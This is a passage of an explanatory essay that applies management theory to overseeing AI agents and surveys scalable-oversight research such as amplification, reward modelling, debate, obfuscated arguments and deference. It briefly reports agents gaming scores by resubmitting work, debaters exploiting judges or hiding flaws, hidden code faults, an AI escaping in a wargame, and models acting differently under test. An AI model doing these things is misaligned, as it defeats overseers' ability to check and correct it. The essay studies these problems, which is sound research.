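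A company's research laboratory can use neither method. Nobody knows which steps lead to a breakthrough, and the value of a discovery may not be clear for decades. Ouchi thinks such organisations have to select people carefully, train them in shared values over a long period, and reward those who display the right attitudes. He calls this clan control. Hospitals use it too, because teams do much of the work and nobody can measure exactly what each person contributed.

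The scheme gives roughly this pattern for the bookshop. Ouchi didn't discuss these levels, so the entries are judgements based on the evidence so far.

| Level | Does the owner understand how to do it? | Can anyone measure the result? | Control that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step (one edit) | Only with the developer's plan and some knowledge of code | Partly, with automated tests | Have someone who knows the plan watch the work |
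| Feature (the button) | Partly | Mostly, for whether it works | Measure the result |
| Project (the redesign) | Poorly | Yes, if the shop has enough visitors for an experiment | Measure the result |
| Strategy (selling online) | Hardly | Only after years, and mixed with luck | Choose someone with good judgement who shares the owner's aims |

Where a piece of work falls depends on the manager as well as the work. An experienced programmer could judge the button by watching the developer write it, while the owner could only try it out. A single feature can also need more than one kind of control. The owner can test whether the checkout charges the right price, but may not be able to measure whether it is secure or know how to make it secure.

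Ouchi warns against judging work by imprecise measures of its results, because employees then learn to do a narrow range of things that score well and may harm the organisation. Watching the work can also mislead managers who wrongly believe they understand it. In the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people often accepted an agent's wrong answer because its process seemed reasonable.

Managers can avoid much of the checking if they can buy in a competitive market. Ouchi studied a company whose purchasing department had only 22 employees but bought about 100,000 different items a year from some 3,000 manufacturers. The company's warehouses employed about 1,400 people. The buyers asked three or four manufacturers for a price and considered their past reliability, so they didn't need to judge whether each one made its parts efficiently.

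The warehouse had more staff partly because its workers also had to move and pack the goods. Managers didn't make up a smaller share of purchasing either, at 3 of 22 people compared with about 150 of 1,400 in the warehouse. Purchasing had less checking to do because its buyers could skip some checks on suppliers. A bookshop owner can likewise compare three quotes for a button, but if the owner can't tell which developer does good work, competition will keep the price down without ensuring quality.

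Clan control also has weaknesses. It takes years to build and works badly when staff often leave. Because the manager relies on people's aims, mistakes can go uncorrected for a long time if those aims are wrong. Ouchi concludes that people must be able either to trust each other or to monitor each other closely, so a company that can't measure performance precisely needs employees who want nearly the same thing.

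### When the boss approves and the subordinate decides

A manager who keeps the right to approve every decision may still have little influence over what is decided. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Real authority depends on who has the information.

Suppose the bookshop's owner and developer are choosing among several designs for the new site, some of them disastrous. The owner studies the options and finds the best one with probability E. The developer finds a favourite with probability e. If the owner knows which is best, the owner picks it. Otherwise, the owner accepts the developer's proposal, since choosing blindly would be worse. The developer therefore decides with probability

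(1 − E) · e.

With E at 50% and e at 60%, the developer decides 30% of the time. If the owner takes on so much other work that E falls to 10%, the developer decides at least 54% of the time, although the rules have not changed. The developer also now has more reason to study the options, which may raise e. If e rises to 80%, the developer decides 72% of the time.

How much this costs the owner depends on how often the developer's favourite is also best for the shop. Call that share a, and count the best design as worth 1 and any other as worth nothing. The owner can expect

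E + (1 − E) · e · a.

If a is 80%, becoming overloaded lowers the expected value only from 0.74 to about 0.68, which the time saved may justify. If a is 30%, the value falls from 0.59 to 0.32. Approving without looking can therefore be sensible, but only when the two people want similar things.

Aghion and Tirole also say that subordinates gain real authority when decisions are urgent or when they have several superiors. Jaques and colleagues saw something similar in the Army, where large staffs gave even very important policy work to relatively junior officers for a first draft. Senior officers then found it hard to escape the draft's framing of the problem. They could still reject any draft, but they had lost some control over which options they considered.

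Claude Code's users may be in a similar position. They keep formal authority over every command, but they approve more than nine in ten of the agent's requests, and the agent has most of the information and makes most of the decisions.

### Paying for results under uncertainty

A company can also give up some control and pay for results. Economists have traditionally argued that companies should do this less when conditions are uncertain, because a worker who does everything right can still lose pay through bad luck. Prendergast (2002), in *The Tenuous Trade-off between Risk and Incentives*, explains why companies often do the opposite. When conditions are stable, the boss knows what the worker should do, and can give orders and check that the worker follows them. When conditions are uncertain, the boss doesn't know, so it makes sense to pay for results and let the worker decide what to do.

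Suppose the bookshop employs a sales representative who visits schools in one town a day. The best town brings in £100 and any other brings in £50. On 90% of days, the representative knows which town is best. Measuring sales well enough to pay by results costs £10 a day, and checking where the representative went costs nothing.

In a familiar region, the owner also knows the best town 90% of the time. Giving orders then earns £95 a day on average, compared with £85 for delegating and paying by results. In a new region where the owner is right only 40% of the time, giving orders earns £70 and delegating still earns £85. If the owner delegated there without paying by results, the representative might choose the town with the shortest drive.

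This argument applies only when someone can measure the result in time. It applies to the sales representative and perhaps to the redesign, but not to a strategy whose results take years and depend heavily on luck. Boards tend to reward that luck along with skill.

Field studies mostly support the link between uncertainty and delegation. Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2007), in *Technology, Information, and the Decentralization of the Firm*, used data on French and British companies in the 1990s. They reasoned that head office can learn from other companies' experience with a technology, and needs to rely on local managers when there is little of it. Companies were indeed more likely to delegate if they were close to the technological frontier, young, or in an industry whose companies differed a lot from one another.

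They measured delegation mainly by whether a company organised its units as profit centres, whose managers are responsible for both costs and revenue. Head office gives up many detailed decisions but gets a clear number to judge each manager by. Companies that delegated this way were therefore also monitoring results, as Prendergast's argument predicts.

*Price Delegation and Performance Pay* (Lo, Dessein and colleagues, 2016) uses a survey of industrial sales departments to study individual employees. Companies that gave salespeople more freedom to set prices also tied more of their pay to performance. Sales are unusually easy to count, so the same pattern may not appear among researchers or nurses.

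Both studies report correlations, and neither randomly assigned companies to a form of control. They show what companies chose, which isn't necessarily what worked best. A manager can't use either study to estimate how many bad decisions a profit target or a commission would have let through.

### Passing only the exceptions upward

In Garicano's 2000 model of a company as a knowledge hierarchy, managers don't routinely review work. Workers try every problem first and pass on to managers only those they can't solve. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, described his job this way in 1924: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions."

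Let k be the share of problems that a worker can solve, and let h be the time an expert needs to help with one problem, as a fraction of the time the worker spends on each. One expert can then support

n = 1 / (h · (1 − k))

workers. If workers solve 90% of their problems and h is 0.2, one expert can support 50 of them. If they learn to solve 95%, the expert can support 100.

This arrangement relies on workers knowing which problems they can't solve. Suppose that out of every 100 problems, a worker can't solve ten but notices only five of them, and hands in wrong answers to the rest. The expert then receives five questions instead of ten and seems able to support 100 workers, but 5% of all problems end with a wrong answer that nobody notices. To catch those, the expert would have to check the 95 answers that workers thought were right. If each check takes 5% of the time a worker spends on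 a problem and catches every error, the expert will spend more than twice as long checking answers as solving the ten hard problems, and can support only about 15 workers.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2024) adds AI agents to this kind of model. Companies can rent computing power and turn it into agents, all with the same fixed level of knowledge. Computing power is plentiful compared with human time, so human time limits how much people and AI can do together.

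The effects depend on how much the AI agents know. If they know about as much as ordinary workers, the most knowledgeable experts switch to helping the agents with problems they can't solve. The remaining human workers have to get help from less knowledgeable people, and companies become smaller and less productive. If the agents know as much as the experts, the least knowledgeable people take their hard problems to AI, and some former experts go back to routine work. Companies then become larger and more productive.

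Ide and Talamàs also consider AI that can give advice but can't do the work on its own. Such AI tends to help the least knowledgeable people most, because it answers their questions without competing for their jobs. But a rule that keeps AI in an advisory role makes total output lower than it would be with autonomous AI.

For overseeing AI, the main lesson is that knowledgeable people's time becomes scarcer as agents become cheaper. The model includes the time needed to help with a problem, but not the time needed to find wrong answers that look right. This omission matters even more with advanced AI, because a worker who asks the AI about a problem that is too hard for them may have no way to tell whether the answer is correct.

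The model also takes people's knowledge as given. Ide and Talamàs cite reports that junior investment bankers have less contact with senior partners now that AI does some of the work they used to share. If junior staff used to learn judgement from that contact, fewer people may later be able to handle the exceptions.

### Which controls carry over to AI agents?

Rewarding an AI model for good outcomes during training is partly equivalent to paying by results. Like the commission paid to Prendergast's sales representative, it lets the model find methods its supervisors don't know. But training mostly shapes the model before the job begins, whereas a commission influences the representative every day. A shop owner can't offer an agent a bonus for the redesign, and there is no good reason to think it would work harder to avoid dismissal. Training on measured results also brings the problem Ouchi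 warned about. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, for example, agents resubmitted the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by luck.

A career gives an employer years of evidence about someone, and gives the employee a reason to protect their reputation. An AI company also has a reputation to lose, but its models change every few months, and a good record for one version is weaker evidence about the next. This makes clan control harder to use with AI models. Developers can train a model on the values they want, but they can't watch it work with colleagues for years before giving it more responsibility.

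Close monitoring may have fewer drawbacks with AI agents than with employees. Ouchi thinks that obvious surveillance makes employees less committed, and in Aghion and Tirole's model a subordinate puts in less effort when the boss is likely to overrule them. An AI agent has no obvious reason to react in either way. But reviewing its work still takes up valuable time, and people still get tired of approving requests.

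Time is a poor limit for agents because they work so fast. Suppose the bookshop lets an agent buy online advertisements at £5 each, and the owner checks the results at the end of an eight-hour day. At one purchase a minute, a mistaken agent could spend £2,400 before anyone noticed. A spending limit of £100 would stop it after 20 minutes. Laner and colleagues' preferred measure, the resources someone can commit before a check, therefore suits agents better than Jaques's time-span.

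The owner of an AI agent can also test it hundreds of times before giving it the job, which no employer can do with a person. If the agent handles 300 independent test cases without a serious error, the owner can be 95% confident that its true rate of serious errors is below 1%. That could still mean up to 100 serious errors in 10,000 real cases. The result also holds only if the tests resemble the real work, and an agent that can recognise a test might behave differently in one.

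Another method is to replay a decision. After a failed run, the owner can restore the agent to the point just before its mistake and run it ten more times. If it makes the same mistake nine times, the fault is probably in how it approaches the problem. If it makes the mistake only once, the owner may have been unlucky. Employers can't do this with people, who would remember what happened the first time. Replay works only for the agent and its software, so it can't show how customers would have reacted to a different email.

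Repeated testing even helps a little with strategy. In an afternoon, an AI could judge 153 past business decisions, the number needed to tell a moderately good strategist from someone tossing a coin. But the AI may have read about the outcomes in training, and the records usually show only what happened to the option the company chose. The method is more promising for narrow forecasts, such as next month's orders, where new results keep arriving.

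Copying makes each test more useful, because what the owner learns about one copy applies to all of them, but an undetected fault also affects every copy. Suppose each of 50 human bookkeepers has an independent 2% chance of misunderstanding a new tax rule. On average, one of them will get it wrong, and a colleague may notice the difference. If the bookkeepers are instead 50 copies of one AI, there is a 2% chance that they all apply the rule wrongly, and otherwise they all apply it correctly. The average number of mistaken bookkeepers is the same, but comparing the copies' answers would not reveal the mistake. An outside accountant who looked at a single tax return could find it.

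## Which level do proposals for supervising advanced AI rely on?

An accountant can catch a misapplied tax rule by looking at one return, but no single check would be enough for some of the work people may want from AI. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the examples of setting economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network. One person can't take in enough information to judge such work, and waiting several years to see whether the economy grows is too slow for training an AI. Researchers working on scalable oversight therefore look for a smaller judgement that a person can make, and for a reason to think the larger judgement follows from it.

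| Proposal | What a person judges | Level of that judgement | What connects it to the whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification | Which subquestions to ask and how to combine the answers | Step | The task splits into parts that can be handled separately |
| Recursive reward modelling | The finished result, with help from AI assistants | Feature or project | Judging is easier than doing, and the assistants cover everything important |
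| Debate between two AIs | The last point in dispute | Step | An honest debater can find the flaw in a false argument |
| Deference | The AI itself, on other work | None | An AI that does well on work people can check also does well on the rest |

### Splitting a question until the pieces are easy

Christiano and colleagues propose iterated amplification, which trains an AI on the answers of one person working with several copies of that AI.

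1. The person receives a question and writes a subquestion that would help to answer it.
2. A copy of the AI answers the subquestion.
3. After a fixed number of subquestions, the person uses the answers to answer the original question.
4. The AI learns to give the team's answer without the team.
5. Copies of the improved AI join the person, and the process starts again.

At first the AI answers at random, so the person has no useful help and can answer only easy questions. Once the AI has learned to answer those, the person can use its answers to work out slightly harder ones, which the AI learns next. To save the person's time, a second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers.

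The bookshop's owner might split "Should we sell online?" into questions about postage, customers and competitors, and an AI might split the postage question into parcel weights and carriers' prices. The owner would never have to weigh a parcel, but someone would still have to decide whether cheap postage and mild interest from customers justify giving up a second shop. Christiano and colleagues say that combining answers usually involves value judgements as well as facts, and that the AI learns what counts as a good answer from how the person combines them. Splitting a strategy therefore means the owner has less information to take in, but the hardest judgement may remain in the final step.

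Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five small computing problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The AI learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a problem, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a fixed program did the splitting, so the experiments did not test whether people can split real tasks this way.

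### Assistants for judging the whole result

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes using AI to help a person judge the finished result.

1. A person judges the results of a first AI agent on a simple task. A reward model learns to predict these judgements, and the agent trains on its predictions.
2. The first agent helps the person to judge a second agent's results on a harder task.
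3. A reward model learns from these assisted judgements, and the second agent trains on its predictions.
4. The second agent helps the person to judge a third, and so on.

One of their examples is an AI that writes fantasy novels. Judging a novel takes a long time, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the prose. Each task is simpler than writing a novel. A person then judges the novel as a whole, so this is the only one of the proposals that asks people to judge finished features or projects.

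The method depends on the assumption that judging results is easier than producing them. Leike and colleagues make an exception for yes-or-no questions, where judging an answer can be as hard as finding it unless the AI also explains its reasoning. The assistants also have to assess every important aspect of the result, because training can push the AI in any direction on an aspect they miss. For example, if no assistant checks for plagiarism, the AI could learn to copy its plots. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent list the aspects to assess and another point out what is missing.

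They leave open whether small mistakes by one agent lead to larger mistakes in the next. Some evidence suggests that a single round of assistance helps. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which AI critics helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes reported problems that didn't exist. Finding more flaws doesn't guarantee a better verdict, and in the test by Leike's later team at OpenAI, people with a critic's help weren't clearly better at deciding whether code was correct. Assistants also can't shorten the wait for delayed results. An assistant could forecast the bookshop's online sales in five years, but the owner would then be relying on the forecast.

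### Debates that end in one checkable point

In *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two AIs compete to convince a person.

1. Both AIs receive the same question.
2. Each gives an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The person decides which of them gave the most useful true information.
5. The winner's gain is the loser's loss, so each AI has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

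Suppose a traveller asks where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, Bob wins. The traveller never has to compare the two places' beaches, temperatures and prices.

Irving and colleagues' central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, one line of argument between two strong debaters can be good evidence about all the arguments they could have made. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) notes that if every claim splits into q smaller ones and this happens d times, checking all the smallest claims takes q to the power of d judgements. If q is ten and d is four, that is 10,000 judgements, while a debate that follows one path needs one.

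Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,499 primes below a million, which is one too many. She also has to say how many are in each half of the range. The two counts must add up to her total, so at least one is wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, and they repeat the process. After about 20 halvings they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. In theory, debaters with unlimited computing power could settle any question in a class that contains NP and is probably much larger. Irving and colleagues present this result only as an analogy for debates judged by people.

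"AI Safety via Debate" reports a small experiment in which agents debated which handwritten digit an image showed by revealing a few of its pixels to a simple judging program. With six pixels, the debate raised the program's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a debate about a large pull request might go. One AI writes the code, and the other claims that a certain function gives the wrong result for a certain input. The first AI traces the calculation, and the dispute narrows to whether some borrowed code behaves as its documentation says, then to which version of that code the live system uses, which a person can look up. The judge doesn't need to understand the rest of the pull request, because the debaters have made this step self-contained. But the judge also trusts that the pull request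 is sound if the second AI could find no better objection.

### What OpenAI lost in summaries of summaries

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) tried splitting up a task that people do well but slowly. They cut each book into about 200 passages and had a version of the language model GPT-3 summarise each one. They then joined these summaries in groups of 10 to 13 and had the model summarise each group. One or two more rounds usually produced a summary of the whole book. The model also received earlier summaries from the same level, which provided some context about the story so far.

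People trained the model by writing example summaries and by choosing the better of two. They judged each summary only against its source text, so nobody had to read a whole book. The source text was a passage at the lowest level and a set of other summaries at higher levels. Reading and summarising a whole book took a person more than 13 hours, over 50 times as long as one of these smaller tasks.

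People saved this time by judging only a sample of the passages and relying on the model to apply what it had learned to the rest. Splitting the book wouldn't have saved time by itself. According to Wu and colleagues, people needed about 2.5 minutes to read a passage and 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries of it. Doing this for all 200 passages would take about 13 hours, as long as reading and summarising the book.

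To judge the final summaries, the researchers still needed people who had read the books. They chose 40 popular books from 2020, which were too recent to be in the model's training data. Two people read each book and rated its summaries from 1 to 7. The best model's summaries received a 6 just over 5% of the time and a 5 just over 15%, and on average they were much worse than summaries by people. The final summaries also scored well below the summaries at each separate level, so anyone who had looked only at the ratings for separate levels would have overestimated the final result.

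Some of the quality was lost because mistakes carried over from one level of summary to the next. If a passage's summary was wrong, the person judging the next level had only that wrong summary to compare with. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for a character's hand, and the rest of the chapter shows that he wants a dance. The model saw only the passage and wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage.

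Other information disappeared because it seemed unimportant at the time. A detail in a detective story may not matter until the last chapter, and resentment between two characters may build through moments too small to appear in any chapter summary. Many of the final summaries read like lists of events. The model's highest-rated summary of Barack Obama's memoir begins with the 2008 election and leaves out his youth and marriage, which the best human summary describes. A model trained only on the first part of each book's tree did about as well as one trained on all of it, so further training on the higher levels didn't help.

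Wu and colleagues suggest that people could have caught more mistakes by looking back at the original text. Their model could read only about 1,500 words at a time. Current models can read a whole novel at once, so it would no longer need to be split up. The same losses could still occur in work too large for any person or model to take in, such as reviewing an entire field of research.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

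Debate has to work even if one debater is trying to mislead the judge, which the model that summarised books wasn't doing. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes tests in which people played both the debaters and the judges, often on physics questions. Dishonest debaters found several ways to win, such as making a vague statement and later choosing whichever meaning suited them. The researchers dealt with this by allowing cross-examination of a copy of the debater saved when the statement was made, so the copy doesn't know how the debate continued.

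Researchers studying debate as a way to supervise AI found no fix for obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater presents a long argument whose steps each look plausible. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither can tell which step is at fault.

Barnes and Christiano give the example of a number that is the product of two primes and too large for anyone to factor in practice. A standard test quickly shows that the number has factors without finding them. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, and splits this into the claims that it has no factor below a certain size and that it has none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't say which without finding the factors. In the earlier example of counting primes, Bob could tell which half was wrong only because he could count the primes himself.

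A judge probably wouldn't fall for this argument, because the honest debater could explain why the factors are so hard to find. Barnes and Christiano could not find a similar way to expose the arguments about physics. To build such an argument, a debater picks a smaller claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if their answer is wrong. They argue that this claim supports their answer, then defend the claim in the same way. After many rounds, they are either defending something true or have slipped in enough false claims to support almost anything.

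Suppose an honest argument and a dishonest one each have 1,000 steps, and a single flaw ruins the dishonest one. A judge who checks 50 steps at random has only a 5% chance of finding that flaw, and otherwise both arguments look perfect. But if it took at least 60 flaws to overturn the conclusion, 50 checks would find at least one about 95% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore conclude that people can trust only arguments that are short enough to search or robust enough to survive a few mistakes. They think the same limit applies to amplification, and that many important decisions can't be justified by such arguments.

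Experts often know things that they can't prove to a layperson in a reasonable number of steps, and AI systems may have the same difficulty. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a short piece of reasoning by an AI can become impossibly long when every step has to be simple enough for a person to judge. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which sets out what developers would need to show before relying on debate, names obfuscated arguments as the main way a debate could reach a different result from checking everything.

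### Probabilities instead of a known flaw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate to deal with this problem. Alice, the prover, has to make a case, but Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find the flaw in it.

1. Alice answers the question and splits her case into a few subclaims.
2. Bob estimates how likely each combination of them is to be true, which also gives a probability for each subclaim.
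3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too low, too high or about right.
4. She splits that subclaim into smaller ones, Bob estimates their probabilities, and they continue in the same way.
5. At the lowest level, a person judges one small claim.

In each round, Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and she gains points if she is right and loses points if she is wrong. Suppose she offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can give each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, so on average she gains nothing. Bob's estimates still count against her overall answer, because they imply that one of the ten is false.

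Bob could use the same tactic against an honest Alice by casting a little doubt on everything she says. The method therefore requires her argument to be stable. If each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most

ρ · ε,

where a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies support. A majority would still support it if slightly less than a sixth of all the studies turned out to be flawed, and ρ is 4 in this case. If a conclusion needs all of 20 subclaims to be true, ρ is 20, so 1% doubt about each can add up to 20% doubt about the conclusion. The bookshop's plan to sell online, which fails if any one of its main assumptions is wrong, is less stable than an estimate of demand based on hundreds of customers' answers.

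The method also assumes that an honest Alice can correctly answer every subclaim she raises. If either assumption fails, a true answer may lose. But Bob can still beat false arguments on average, using what Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe as about as much computing as Alice. They think it is reasonable to reject unstable arguments, since the method can't be used to distinguish the true ones from the false ones. In July 2026 they published a corrected definition of stability because an error in the original had undermined their main theorem.

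These results apply to ideal debaters, and real ones could be difficult to train. The theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of rounds of splitting. With a ρ of 4 and three rounds, this minimum is only 1/256. The actual reward may be higher, but a reward this small would be hard to detect among the ordinary inconsistencies of human judges. The computation Bob needs in the proof also grows very quickly with the number of subclaims per round, and going from three to ten multiplies it by several million.

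The theorem also assumes that the person's final judgement is correct. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* objects that in research, some of the small questions remain matters of opinion, such as how much an experiment on one AI model reveals about whether another is secretly working against its developers. Experienced researchers often disagree about such questions, as they did about the proposals in *TASTE*. Splitting a question is still useful if the pieces are easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research.

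### Oversight games and experiments with debate

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how far a weaker AI can supervise a stronger one. They had language models play four games in which a guard tries to stop or see through an opponent. They rated the models with the Elo system from chess, in which a player rated 400 points below their opponent has about a 9% chance of winning. For each game, they estimated how much guards and opponents improved with general ability, which they measured using a public ranking of chatbots.

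They then calculated what would happen if a trusted model supervised a slightly stronger one, which then supervised a stronger one still. The overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage, as with a chain of AI steps. The table shows the results for a total gap of 400 points in general ability, with the best number of stages for each game.

| Game | What the guard has to do | Chance of success |
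|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one secret killer among six players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a fault hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping from its company | 9.4% |

Debate had the highest success rate only because a judge guessing at random is right half the time. Success generally became less likely as the gap in ability grew. Encouragingly, more capable models were better at judging debates but weren't clearly better at winning them. In tests with faults hidden in code, extra ability helped the attackers more than the guards, mainly because weaker attackers often failed to write a working fault.

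These estimates are rough because Engels and colleagues calculated the chances of success for several stages of supervision from games with only one stage, in which models played roles in simplified situations. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are out of date for current AI. The calculation does show that dividing supervision into stages does not guarantee success if each stage is unreliable.

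Two experiments from 2026 tested whether debate helps a judge at all. Elasky and colleagues used programming problems and logic puzzles with known answers. A strong model proposed a solution, a critic of the same strength agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In three of five pairings of strong and weak models, the critic raised the judge's score by 7–16 percentage points, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference.

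The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them. Elasky and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings. They also found that almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement and further argument added no measurable benefit. In these tasks, a single critic was useful in much the same way as one of Leike and colleagues' assistants. The experiment provided no evidence that narrowing a dispute to one point brings an extra benefit, though it might on larger tasks.

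*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people. Participants chose between two claims about an unfamiliar scientific or technical subject, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They then read a debate in which each AI had three short turns, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised it to 65.3%. Accuracy didn't improve when a single AI argued for one answer, which was sometimes the wrong one.

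Debate helped AI judges less reliably. In one comparison, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, although that drop could be due to chance. This matters because developers would use AI judges for most debates during training, as people don't have time to judge them all. Carro and colleagues report mixed results from other recent work on training with debate. In one experiment, training with debate made models better at mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In another, it led to less reward hacking than a standard method.

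All these experiments used questions that a person or model could read in a few minutes. None tested whether a chain of small judgements can establish the value of a large project.

### Does recursion repeat the delegator's mistakes?

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth objects to the basic idea of delegating in layers. In Christiano's idealised version of amplification, a person does a little work and hands subquestions to several AIs. Each AI does the same, and so on until the questions are trivial. Wentworth calls this "the infinite bureaucracy". If the main obstacle to delegation is that people don't know what they want or what to look out for, adding layers repeats the problem at every level. Wentworth expects the result to resemble a large, badly run organisation.

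When splitting up the project, the bookshop's owner could overlook how the new button performs on old phones. None of the subquestions would cover it, and the AIs could answer all of them correctly without anyone noticing the problem. If the AIs had learned to split questions by imitating the owner, they would probably overlook the same things.

The damage depends on whether the layers make the same mistakes. Suppose each layer loses 10% of the important considerations. If the losses are independent, only about 59% survive five layers (0.9 to the fifth power). If every layer has the same blind spots, 90% survive, but no layer can recover the missing tenth. If the losses are independent but each layer has a critic who restores half of what it loses, about 77% survive. So layers don't have to make things steadily worse, and a critic whose blind spots differ from the owner's would be especially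 valuable.

According to Wentworth, Christiano thinks that delegation basically works, in which case there is no reason not to repeat it. One reader of the post defended this view by arguing that nobody could build everything they use, and that imperfect delegation is still far better than none. The reader also argued that a sensible supervisor would allow for the chance that an AI is untrustworthy, give it tasks that are easy to check, and act on its answers only when the expected benefit outweighs the risk. Another reader thought it was acceptable for checking to miss some errors as long as the system was designed to survive them.

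These replies are persuasive for a shop that can fix a slow button next week, but less so when one overlooked flaw could be disastrous or when the important work is hard to check however it is divided. OpenAI's book summaries partly support both sides. Layers of delegation produced a few good summaries of books that nobody had read during training, but most were poor, and the ratings at each separate level didn't show how poor.

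### Trusting the worker instead of checking the work

*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers what to do when people can't check the work at any level. Full deference means letting AI systems do virtually all the work of developing their successors, managing other dangers and making strategic decisions, with no safeguard that would still work if the systems turned against people. Redwood expects avoiding deference to become increasingly impractical as AI improves, because anyone who insists on human decisions will fall behind. It says that deferring in a hurry would be hugely risky and that having more time for safety work would be much better.

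People who defer to an AI judge the worker instead of the work, as in Ouchi's clan control or when a manager hires a trusted strategist. They can test the AI on tasks with known answers, but the work they want it to do may be very different. The AI has to pursue their interests on vague, open-ended problems where results come slowly or never. It also needs good judgement on these problems, since an honest AI could still choose a bad strategy.

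Redwood Research hopes that an imperfect first AI, if it is trustworthy and wise enough, will make its successors more so, and that they will do the same for theirs. It calls the range of starting points from which this happens the "Basin of Good Deference". The starting point matters because changes compound over generations. In a simple model where some measure of an AI's flaws starts at 10%, the flaws fall to about 1% after ten generations if each generation reduces them by a fifth, but rise to about 62% if each increases them by a fifth. This is Leike and colleagues' open question about accumulating mistakes again, except that here people can't check the intermediate results.

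Redwood Research is fairly confident that such a basin exists, but unsure how it works and how hard it is to reach. It puts the chance that the AIs will manage the risks, given a good start, at probably over 90%, even if they are only about a month ahead of outside dangers such as rival AI projects. This is a personal estimate, and the discussion mostly assumes that developers have already done what may be the hardest parts, which are ruling out AIs that secretly work against them and making sure that behaviour in tests isn't misleading.

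To improve the odds, Redwood Research recommends deferring to AIs that are only slightly more capable than the job requires. Such systems are easier to oversee on any given task and less likely to be deceptive. They would still work quickly, perhaps more than 30 times as fast as a person. People can also defer on some tasks before others. If an AI is trustworthy at research but not at strategy, people can keep making strategic decisions until a later system is good enough. Even after full deference, Redwood Research wants people to keep control of long-term questions about values, such as how the world should be governed.

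## At which level do people oversee AI work today?

Redwood Research is concerned with a future in which people can't check AI work at any level. People still check a lot of it today, and the best evidence on how comes from software. Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that agents opened more than 40% of the pull requests on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, in September 2026, up from 17% in March. Developers seldom watch these agents work. They do most of their checking after the agent has finished, but reviewers say they now ask different questions about the result.

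### From the code to its purpose

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company, most of whom had some of the heaviest reviewing loads there. In July and August 2026 they also surveyed a random sample of developers who had recently commented on code, and about 9% (2,590 people) responded. Of these, 322 who had worked as developers before AI began writing code answered questions about how reviewing had changed.

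| Change since AI began writing code | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| My review has shifted towards higher-level concerns, such as design and intent | 71% | 14% |
| I spend more effort checking that a change addresses the right problem | 56% | 15% |
| Authors discuss design with me less in advance | 44% | 20% |
| Reviewing drains me more than before | 56% | 24% |

(For the third row, the paper's text gives 56% and 15%, which seem to come from the row above.)

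In Bacchelli and Bird's sample from before AI coding tools, only about 1% of review comments concerned high-level problems, so the change developers described to Newman and colleagues could be big. But the developers were describing their own habits, and the study didn't count comments or test whether reviewers judge design well. People with strong feelings about AI may also have been more likely to respond.

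Reviewers still check AI work one pull request at a time, but they now ask higher-level questions about it. The bookshop's reviewer, for example, receives a finished "save for later" button and spends less time on whether each line is correct and more on whether the button should reuse the wish list, or whether the shop needs the button at all.

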